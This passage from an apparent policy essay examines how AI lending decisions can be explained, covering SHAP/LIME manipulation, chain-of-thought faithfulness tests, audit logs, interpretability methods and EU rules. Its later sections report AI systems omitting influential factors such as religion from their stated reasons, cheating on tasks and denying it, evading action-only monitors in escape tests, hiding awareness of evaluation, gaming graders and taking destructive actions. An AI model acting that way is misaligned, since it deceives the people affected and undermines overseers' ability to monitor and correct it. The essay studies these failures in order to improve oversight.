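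The same research shows that stability isn't enough. Replacing the random sample with a few typical cases made the explanations more stable, but they could then differ sharply from those based on the full data. A bank could also make every rerun identical by reusing the same random numbers, but the repeated explanation would still be arbitrary.

### Explanations in a dispute

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone, such as a dishonest lender, can build a model that discriminates by race or gender and still get innocent-looking explanations of it from both methods.

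An honest lender has plenty of freedom too. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes disputes from situations in which everybody wants the same thing. Developers debugging their own model want the truth about it, and LIME can help them find it. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the model relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared almost only in the atheist posts.

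A refused loan is different, because the bank writes the explanation and the applicant may use it against the bank. Bordt and colleagues show how much the bank can choose:

- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions. SHAP could still give quite different reasons where they agreed.
- **The counterfactual.** In the German loan data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations under a common type of opaque model.
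- **The reference group.** In a small invented dataset with two groups of people, switching the reference from one group to everybody moved almost the whole attribution from one input to another.

The bank wouldn't have to state anything false. Suppose it recorded the applicant's income as €30,000 when she earns €40,000, and it suspects the error. If it uses A as the reference, its letter will name debt, a figure she can't dispute, and she might never discover the income mistake that led the bank to refuse the loan.

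Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations can't achieve the law's aims in a dispute. They add that an official who is allowed to run the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing how it treats different groups. This seems right for discrimination, and Wachter and colleagues agree that large-scale statistics reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

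This argument is less convincing for the applicant, who can't run the model and mainly needs to know which facts to check. Bordt and colleagues also argue that a correct explanation doesn't exist for a complicated model. This is true of a ranking of reasons but not of every statement about a decision. "With debts of €10,000 you would have scored 60" is true or false, and anyone with access to the model can check it. An authority can therefore catch a bank that states false counterfactuals, but it will have much more difficulty acting against a bank that picks the most convenient true ones.

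### Mathematical limits

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, if a model is flexible enough, using scores from SHAP and similar methods to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged is generally no better than guessing. Applicants naturally read a negative score for income as meaning that a higher income would help, but they cannot safely infer this from the score.

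The theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. Complete means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the starting point. Linear means that when a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input gets the score it would get if the model used only that input.

Suppose the model uses only income. The Shapley value of income is then the applicant's score minus the reference score, say 50 − 70 = −20. This value doesn't depend on how the model treats incomes slightly above hers, so it doesn't show whether an extra €1,000 would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

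The result has exceptions. In a linear model, the scores are a good guide to the effect of changing a feature. A lender can also train a flexible model so that the score it gives an applicant never falls as her income rises. She then knows that earning more won't lower her score, but she still can't tell from a Shapley value how much more she would need to earn. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the specific question that matters and running the model repeatedly to answer it. For an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision, that amounts to a counterfactual search.

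Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, which concerns rankings of inputs by their overall importance to a model. When inputs are correlated, no ranking can have all of these properties:

- it is faithful to the model;
- it stays the same when the developer retrains the model;
- it puts every input in order, without ties.

Income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, so a model can predict about equally well by relying on either. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and the next may produce one that relies mostly on the ratio. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model therefore has to differ between the two. The core of the proof takes four lines, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with the proof assistant Lean. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public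 datasets.

If the bank's actual model relied on income, an explanation that names income is correct, even if a retrained model would have relied on the ratio. But the reason in the applicant's letter may still be partly an accident of training. A supplier should probably warn the bank about this in its instructions for use, and Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 of the AI Act requires such a warning.

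Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the importance scores, and report a tie where two inputs are interchangeable. In their tests, this cut the share of reversed rankings to below 1%. It works well for technical documentation but less well for the applicant's letter, because the bank owes her an explanation of the procedure it actually applied, and an average over 25 models may not describe the one it used to refuse her. The bank could avoid this problem by also basing its decisions on the average of the 25 models' outputs. With Shapley values and a fixed reference, the averaged explanation would then match the averaged model exactly, because the average of the models' Shapley values is the Shapley value for their average.

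### Fixing the method in advance

Most of these objections depend on someone being able to choose the explanation after seeing the decision. A bank could prevent this by fixing in advance its explanation method and settings, the reference applicants, the distance measure, and the number of reasons it reports. If it recorded these rules where its supervisor could read them, the supervisor could rerun a sample of refusals and check that the letters followed the rules.

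This would stop the bank from using A for one applicant and B for another, but the bank could still choose a convenient rule for everyone. For instance, it could compare each applicant with successful applicants from the same postcode. That rule sounds reasonable, but postcode could then never appear as a reason, however much the model relied on it, because an input that is identical in both files always has a Shapley value of zero. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* makes the underlying point that scores that add up exactly don't show that the references were chosen appropriately.

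A regulator would therefore be better placed than the bank to write the rules. It would have to decide what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to know how she fell short can sensibly be compared with applicants who only just passed, while American credit rules currently accept a comparison with either that group or all applicants. Somebody would also have to be responsible for the explanation software. Gyevnar and colleagues ask whether a provider is at fault if its AI system works properly but the provider chose an unsuitable tool to explain it. The bank's contract with its supplier should answer that.

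For the two-input model, the bank can avoid choosing a reference by writing, "We would have approved you if your debts had been €10,000 or less, or if your income had been €36,000 or more." This doesn't rank the reasons, and a supervisor could verify it in seconds. The applicant would also learn that her income mattered, so she could spot the wrong figure on file.

The approach still works reasonably well with three hundred inputs, as long as changing one input is enough to reverse the refusal. Trying 20 values of each input takes only 6,000 runs of the model, and the bank could report every realistic change that works. Sometimes no single change will. In one of Bordt and colleagues' tests, on medical data, no change to a single input could alter a random forest's prediction. The bank would then have to search combinations of inputs, including 44,850 pairs alone. Many might work, so it would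 again need a rule for choosing among them.

### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the effort to explain black box models is misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that organisations should instead use inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough to serve as their own explanation.

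Part of the case is that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong and nobody knows which. This is a strong argument against methods such as LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one. It doesn't apply to a counterfactual that the bank has checked by running the model itself, because such a counterfactual can be true even if it is incomplete.

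Rudin has other objections to counterfactuals. The smallest change may differ from person to person, because paying off $1,000 of debt may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another. A counterfactual also doesn't help anyone combine the score with facts outside the database. A loan officer who knows about an applicant's foreign loans can't tell from a counterfactual how far to adjust the score, whereas a scorecard would show whether the score already includes them.

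The other argument for simple models is that they are often just as accurate as complex ones. Rudin reports that the two usually differ little in accuracy on tables of meaningful data, such as credit records, once analysts have prepared the data properly. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate on data from a Florida county.

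Fewer inputs also mean fewer mistakes. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of files with 130 entries and 95% of loan files with 300 entries contain at least one. An applicant can check the five facts behind a scorecard herself.

Rudin admits that readable models take expertise and computing effort to build, that many organisations lack the staff, and that a company can't charge much for a formula that fits on an index card. Rudin therefore suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. The milder one would only require companies to report how accurate the best readable models are.

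The milder rule seems well worth adopting, because nobody can judge the trade-off without those figures. It would fit easily into the AI Act's requirements for technical documentation, which already include giving reasons for the main design choices.

Even in a readable model, the main reason for a decision depends on the choice of comparison, as it does with the American refusal notices. But a bank with a short scorecard doesn't need to rank the reasons, because it can show the applicant every line and let her add up the score herself. This doesn't work for a logistic regression with three hundred weights because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, nobody can follow hundreds of contributions at once.

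Whether the bank should switch depends on how much accuracy it would lose. Suppose that, given one borrower who defaults and one who repays, its boosted trees rank the two correctly 80% of the time. If a ten-line scorecard is right 79% of the time, the trees are hard to justify, given how much trouble the bank will have explaining them. If the scorecard is right only 70% of the time, the bank would turn down more people who would have repaid, and those people might not think the clearer letter justified the switch.

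## Whether a language model's stated reasons count as an explanation

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the whole loan file, including letters and bank statements. The model recommends a refusal and drafts a letter telling the applicant that her existing debts were the reason. The letter looks like a lawful explanation because it is short, specific and in plain language, but a language model can give that reason for almost any refused file, whether or not the debts contributed to the refusal.

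### Three texts about one refusal

The bank might offer any of three texts as its explanation:

- The *chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The model takes in what it has written so far as it produces each new word, so this text can influence the decision.
- A justification comes after the decision, in the letter or in reply to a question. It can't have influenced a decision that the model had already made.
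- An activity log is a record, kept by ordinary software, of what the model received, which tools it used, what they returned and who approved the result.

The GDPR entitles the applicant to an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates two questions that this phrase combines: which steps the model took (*process*) and why it gave the answer it did (*influence*). A log is good evidence of process but poor evidence of influence. A chain of thought could in principle be evidence of both, because the model wrote it while reaching the decision.

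A justification given after the decision has the weakest claim to count as an explanation, but it has some value. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites tests of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, who concluded that models' explanations of themselves help people predict how the models behave. However, explanations that are informative on average can still be wrong about a particular applicant.

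The bank may not even have the chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's interface gave customers only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic's could return the full text or a model-written summary, but for some models it returned neither by default. Summarizing adds another step at which a reason can be omitted.

### How researchers test stated reasons

Davies and Bearman describe three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and a test for each. First, the model may have settled on its answer before writing the reasons. To detect this, researchers add something to the prompt that sways the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Second, writing the reasoning may help the model compute its answer even though the words don't describe that computation. To test for this, researchers delete or alter steps and check whether the answer changes as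 it should. Third, the exact wording may carry hidden information. To test for this, researchers rephrase the text without changing its meaning and check whether the model does worse.

Most of the published figures come from the test with an added hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor favours option C.
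3. Count the hint as influential only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Among those cases, count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 12 of those 30, the faithfulness rate is 40%. The other 70 answers don't count because there was no influence to report. A few of the 30 may have changed by chance, since a model with low confidence in its answer can switch after any change to the prompt. The true rate could therefore be somewhat higher.

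Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They put biasing features into prompts, such as example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. These features swayed the models' answers, but the models' stated reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering would acknowledge hints that had influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a bank shouldn't assume that a detailed rationale is truthful because of its detail.

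Young's own experiment covered 12 models with downloadable weights, several of them from early 2026. Their faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. Models acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints that came from a supposed break-in to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those claiming the model had given the same answer before.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Two ways of grading the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. A regulator setting a minimum rate would also have to specify the hints and the grader.

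Young also searched for keywords related to the hint, separately in the chain of thought and in the final answer. The counts are approximate, but the gap is too large for that to matter:

| Model | Chain of thought mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
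| Average of all 12 models | 87.5% | 28.6% |

The applicant's letter corresponds to the right-hand column. The text that reaches the affected person is the most likely of the model's texts to omit the influence. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, since final answers are shorter and nobody had asked the models to list their reasons in them. But if a bank drafted its letters from the final answer alone, they would still have the same omissions.

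Less is public about the leading commercial models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in more powerful models, and Google doesn't systematically publish such results. None of the three companies reports a set of tests that covers all the ways reasoning can mislead.

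### Lending decisions with a missing reason

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on tasks much closer to real loan decisions than exam questions with planted hints. Seven models from 2025 decided on 2,500 invented loan applications, as well as on job and university applications. Another model suggested characteristics that might affect the decisions, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the writing. For each one, the researchers made two versions of each application that differed only in that characteristic, and compared the decisions.

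Suppose that when the researchers varied religion, the model approved only the minority-religion version in 196 of the 2,500 pairs and only the other version in 104. If religion made no difference, these 300 pairs should split about evenly, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. The 196 pairs are 46 more than expected, or 5.3 standard deviations. The difference of 92 approvals is 3.7% of the 2,500 applications.

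Arcuschin and colleagues measured that 3.7-point gap for Claude Sonnet 4. In the pairs where the decision changed, the model cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, a single sentence about religious affiliation turned a refusal into an approval. The refusal would have seemed sensible on its own, but the debt-to-income ratio it treated as disqualifying was identical in the approved version, where the model treated it as outweighed by good credit.

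Five of the seven models favoured women in the loan task by about 1.5 to 3 points, usually without citing gender. Two models approved formally written applications 3 to 4 points more often, again mostly without mentioning the tone. These effects are small compared with those of income or debt, but they would still change the outcome for some applicants, who would not learn the reason from the model's text. Training a model to reason at length did not seem to help, since a reasoning model and a similar ordinary one had the same number of unmentioned factors.

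The experiment was limited because its applications were synthetic and changing a name or sentence can alter more than the intended characteristic. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the suggested characteristics for that reason. They also counted a factor as mentioned even when the reasoning dismissed it. Grok 4.1 Fast looked the most open of the seven partly because it wrote things like "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A letter telling an applicant that her religion played no part in the decision would likewise count as mentioning religion, even if the claim were false.

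The bank can use the same method on a single refusal by running the applicant's file 50 times unchanged and 50 times with much lower debts. If the model recommends refusal 45 times with her real debts and 44 times with the lower ones, the reason in the letter is almost certainly wrong. If it recommends refusal only 5 times with the lower debts, her debts did matter. This test applies the counterfactual search that works on scoring models to a claim the model wrote itself. Checking that the letter leaves nothing out is harder, because a file full of prose has countless features and somebody would have to think of testing each one.

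### Training and unwritten reasoning

A supplier might try to solve the problem by penalising the model in training whenever its reasoning mentions religion. Davies and Bearman warn against this because it can teach a model to hide the reasoning while the behaviour stays the same. The bank's files would then omit religion even where it had influenced a decision. A better approach is to reward reasoning that is informative about the model's output. Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that this made the final answers depend more on the reasoning. They tested it on research models, so a bank would need evidence about the product it uses.

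*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a respectable argument for trusting a chain of thought on hard problems. It points out that language models of the usual design can do only so much computation before producing the next word, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. But the text can still leave out some of the reasoning, and a loan decision may not need a long series of steps at all. Two papers from late 2026 reported that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down: *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by OpenAI researchers including Pachocki. The bank should therefore expect to be able to rely on this argument less with each new model.

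### The comparison with human officials

A common reply is that people explain their own decisions no better. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues have argued that it is a double standard to demand more of algorithms than of human decision-makers, whose brains nobody can inspect either. An experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977 gives them some support. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when asked. This was in effect a hint test on people, and they did about as badly as the worst models. On this argument, if the law accepts a loan officer's reconstructed reasons, it should accept the model's.

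The comparison does show that perfect faithfulness can't be the legal standard, since no human could meet it. But courts don't simply accept an officer's reasons. They have ways of testing them, and these carry over to a language model unevenly:

| What a court can do | With a loan officer | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Punish a false statement | Yes | Only by punishing the bank or its staff |
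| Ask about the decision later | Yes, relying on a fallible memory | The model usually has no memory of it and reads the file afresh |
| Compare the reasons with records from the time | Emails and notes | The log and the chain of thought, if the bank kept them |
| Compare the decision with similar cases | Yes, among the officer's past files | Yes, and it can create new ones |
| Repeat the decision with one fact changed | No | Yes, if the same version of the model is still available |

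The model compares worst with an officer when each is questioned. An officer under cross-examination can try to recall what happened and has a personal reason not to lie. If the bank questions a model months later, it writes a new answer from the same file. A model's answers may be unreliable even soon after the event. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

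A model's stated reasons are easier to test by experiment than a person's. A bank can remove an applicant's religion from the file and rerun the model 50 times in a few minutes, but an officer can't forget the applicant and decide again even once. The law accepts untested human reasons partly because they can't be tested this way, so the double-standard argument supports more scrutiny of the model's reasons. To make such tests possible, the bank has to keep the exact inputs and settings, and its contract should guarantee access to the same version of the model for as long as an applicant can sue.

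Courts also distrust some human reasons because of when they are given. Since a 1943 Supreme Court case, American courts have generally judged a federal agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, rather than those its lawyers thought of afterwards. By analogy, a chain of thought deserves more weight than a justification the model writes after the applicant complains.

Zerilli's side has a better argument if reasons are commitments rather than reports of what happened in somebody's head. An officer who refuses one applicant because of high debts has to treat the next applicant with similar debts the same way or justify the difference. The bank could make that commitment on the model's behalf and test whether the model's decisions are consistent with it. This would protect applicants from arbitrary treatment, but it wouldn't fully answer what the bank "actually applied",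 because a model could refuse everyone with high debts and still have refused this applicant for another reason.

The officer could also adopt the model's reasons. If she reads the file, checks the debts and concludes for herself that they are too high, the letter gives the real reasons for a human decision, even if the model drafted it. If she signs without checking, she has only put her name to reasons she hasn't tested. The letter would be identical in both cases, so only a record of what the officer did could help the applicant tell which had happened.

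### Explaining an agent by its log

Some language models now work as *agents*, which choose their own steps and use tools such as databases and calculators. Since their stated reasons are unreliable, one proposal is to explain their decisions with a record of what they did. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts missing audit trails among the ways agents fail, and gives a loan decision that nobody can audit as an example of opaque reasoning. The AI Act's high-risk rules will require automatic logs, which deployers must normally keep for at least six months. An applicant who complains after that might find that the log of her case has been deleted.

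For the refused loan, the log might show that the agent received the application at 14:02:10, fetched a credit report with one missed payment, and ran an affordability calculator with an income of €30,000. It recommended refusal at 14:02:31, and the officer approved the recommendation nine seconds later. If the applicant earns €40,000, she can see that the agent used the wrong income. The nine-second approval also suggests that no human really made the decision, which strengthens her claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

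The log can also rule out some reasons. If the agent never received the applicant's postcode, it can't have used the postcode directly, although it might have inferred it from her employer's address. The agent could still have used a postcode that its chain of thought doesn't mention. Ordinary software writes the log, so the model can't leave something out of it as it can leave a reason out of a letter, unless it has access to change the log.

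But a log that contains the sentence about the applicant's religion doesn't show whether that sentence affected the recommendation. It records the steps but not how the model weighed the facts between receiving the calculator's result and making the recommendation. Research on catching misbehaviour suggests that this missing information can be important. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

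Watching actions alone may also be getting less effective. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test in which the AI Security Institute had models try to escape from simulated computer environments. Of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made in the weakest environment, 45% succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The institute used a pre-release version without its safeguards, and a loan agent has no comparable reason to evade anyone. Still, the result suggests that a complete list of actions may not make an agent's aims obvious.

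So a log should be a required part of the explanation, but it can be the whole explanation only where the decisive step took place outside the model. The bank can arrange for this, and Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that does it. A language model translates a question into a small computer program, and the program then computes the answer. Because the program carries out the calculation, it is a faithful account of that calculation.

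In the bank's version, the language model would read the letters and statements and fill in the ten lines of a scorecard, and the total score would determine the decision. The model could still misread a payslip, or give a well-written application a higher score on lines that call for judgement, so the bank would do better to limit the scorecard to facts that somebody can check. The applicant could then add up her own score, and the log would show which document the model had taken the €30,000 from.

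## What knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms could prove

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation that a log can't record. Researchers can now show that a model holds certain information, or that changing one component changes an answer. They have much more trouble producing a full explanation of a decision and getting a second team to agree with that explanation, and they can't yet reliably show that a large model lacks a given kind of mechanism.

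### Whether any law demands it

None of the duties in the AI Act, the GDPR or the American laws on credit and frontier models expressly requires anyone to explain a model by its internal mechanisms. The AI Act's Annex IV requires a description of a system's "general logic", and the Commission can inspect a general-purpose model, but neither provision obliges a developer to understand the model's internals. Researchers sometimes write as if EU law required such explanations. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) states that the AI Act "mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems", which goes further than Article 13's duty to let deployers interpret an output.

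Such a duty is most likely to be in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter concerns only the developers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text. It might therefore apply to the maker of the language model behind the bank's chatbot, but not to the supplier of the scoring model. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

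The word "interpretability" doesn't appear in the chapter. These are the passages that come closest:

| Passage | Subject | Required or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.3 | "Lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of systemic risk | Signatories take it into account when identifying risks |
| Appendix 3.2 | Techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators | Required, at a state-of-the-art level; the choice of technique is open |
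| Appendix 3.4 | Evaluators' access to a model's internal values and chains of thought | Required "as appropriate"; no duty to use the access |
| Measure 9.2 | Root-cause analysis of a serious incident | Required, to the best of the developer's knowledge |
| Measure 7.5 | Reports of changes that matter for managing risk, such as reasoning that people find harder to read | Required; harder-to-read reasoning is only an example |
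| Measure 5.1 | New ways of making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent | Optional example |
| Glossary, "internal validity" | Reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" | Optional example |

A developer could follow all of this without tracing how the model produced any of its outputs. The chapter's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations, but no method of reading a model's internals. Even the root-cause analysis only has to cover the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, such as the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

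The best argument for an indirect duty comes from Appendix 3.2. The chapter's definition of deception includes a model detecting that it is under evaluation and then underperforming. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques against such deception, and the chapter defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. If a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, a developer that looks only at outputs may not notice, and would struggle to call its methods state of the art.

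A developer could reply that the appendix's examples, including fine-tuning and prompt engineering, don't involve examining a model's internals. That reply is probably good enough for now. But the standard rises as research advances, so interpretability could become necessary for the largest developers without anyone amending the code.

### Four methods and the claims they support

Suppose an authority wants to know whether the bank's language model takes an applicant's sex into account when it reads her loan file. The model processes the file in layers, and at each layer it computes several thousand numbers for every token. Researchers call these numbers *activations*. The four main methods of studying them support different claims:

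| Method | What researchers do | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier on the activations | The activations contain information about the applicant's sex |
| Sparse autoencoder | Split the activations into features that people can label | A feature that usually marks female applicants was active on this file |
| Activation patching | Copy activations from one run of the model into another | This component carries an effect of sex on the recommendation |
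| Circuit or attribution graph | Map the connections behind a behaviour or an output | The effect passed from her title to the recommendation through these steps |

To build a probe, researchers run the model on several thousand files from applicants whose sex they know, and record the activations at one layer. They then train a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on new files, the activations contain information about sex.

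This isn't surprising when the file begins with "Ms", and it doesn't show that the information affected the recommendation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists mistaking correlation for causation as the typical error with probes, and recommends a follow-up experiment that changes the activations.

Probes need little enough compute to run on every output, so developers are interested in them for monitoring. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, reported that its probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in tests on Llama 3.3 70B, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. At these rates, most flags would be false if deception were rare. If 100 of a million replies were deceptive, such a probe would catch about 97 of them and also flag about 10,000 honest replies, so about one flag in a hundred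 would be correct.

Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, which is that a single neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations *a* from a long list of features *f*, most of which are zero at any one time. Training minimises

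‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

Here *â* is the rebuilt activations, so the first term penalises errors in rebuilding them. The second term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then read the texts on which each feature is most active and give the feature a label, such as "female applicant".

The label may be wrong, or right only most of the time. Lan and colleagues warn of *absorption*, in which a feature fails to activate on some cases it should cover. For example, a more specific "nurse" feature might activate in place of the "female applicant" feature for women who work as nurses. An authority that searched the bank's files for the "female applicant" feature would then miss those women.

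The features also vary from one training run to the next. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, and the autoencoders had only 30% of their features in common. Lan and colleagues note that researchers have found features that look meaningful even in models with random weights, so a convincing label isn't enough evidence by itself.

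Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has a working hypothesis that the field may not need autoencoders. In an image model with some ordinary improvements to its design, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret directly. If the hypothesis holds for language models, auditors would have one less source of disagreement.

Activation patching can support a causal claim. Let *F* be the raw score that the model gives to "approve" minus the raw score that it gives to "refuse". Suppose *F* is −0.8 for the applicant's file, and +0.4 when researchers change only the details that indicate her sex. They run the original file again, but replace one component's activations with those from the second run, and *F* becomes +0.1. The effect of the patch is

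Δ = F(her file, patched) − F(her file) = 0.1 − (−0.8) = 0.9

The total gap between the two files is 1.2, so this component accounts for 75% of it. Orgad and colleagues cite research that used patching to study how a model's clinical predictions depend on patients' demographics.

The authority could have learned that sex matters by comparing the two versions of the file, without access to activations. Working inside the model helps most when there is no word to swap, such as when the model infers her sex from the purchases on her bank statement. Researchers can then look for the pattern of activations that represents sex and neutralise it. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested this approach on hiring decisions in 2025. In realistic settings, the rates at which language models selected candidates for interview differed by race or sex by up to 12 percentage points. Neutralising the relevant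 patterns usually brought the difference below 1 point, and always below 2.5.

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that researchers believe produces a behaviour. To find one, software estimates how much disabling each connection would change the behaviour, keeps the most important connections, and checks how well they reproduce the behaviour on their own. An *attribution graph* is a similar map for a single output, usually with labelled features in place of raw components. In Anthropic's 2025 example, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

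Such a graph comes closest so far to explaining how a model reached a particular answer, but it often fails. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To draw the graphs, they replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute, which predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. A person needed a few hours to understand a graph even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan file can run to thousands. These figures date from early 2025 and may understate what current tools can do. Still, with results like these, the bank couldn't have promised every refused applicant an explanation.

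### What developers have found inside their own models

Developers publish *system cards*, which describe how they tested a new model. In its recent cards, Anthropic uses interpretability mainly to find out what a model represents internally but doesn't write down.

One tool for this is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe. It works in two steps:

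1. A language model turns a set of activations into a written description.
2. A second language model tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone.

Training rewards the pair for rebuilding activations accurately, so a description has to carry information about them. But nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was under evaluation, although its text didn't mention this.

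*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced another technique, which identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point, whether or not it does so. An older approach is to look for labelled features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", which come from a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

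The system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. According to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it was taking them. "Aware" is best read here as a claim about what the model's activations represented. The finding still matters for choosing a remedy, because the developer should teach the model the rule if it didn't represent an action as forbidden, but teaching it the rule again probably won't help if it did.

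According to Digital Applied (2026), a company that analysed the same card, it appears to report hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the model had a high chance of gaming its grader. The model almost never mentioned this awareness in its text. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but not the code itself.

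These findings support the argument from Appendix 3.2, because developers that relied on written reasoning alone would have missed most of these cases. They are weaker as evidence for an authority, because Anthropic chose the model, the tools and which findings to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did release their training code and finished autoencoders for popular open models, so other researchers can at least test the method.

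Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. It long aimed to break models down into components and explain fully how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring activations and investigating incidents. Neither of these requires a complete explanation of the model. One reason for the change is that models now do more reasoning that they do not write out. Another is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on knowing what influenced the model when it acted.

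### Whether a second analyst would agree

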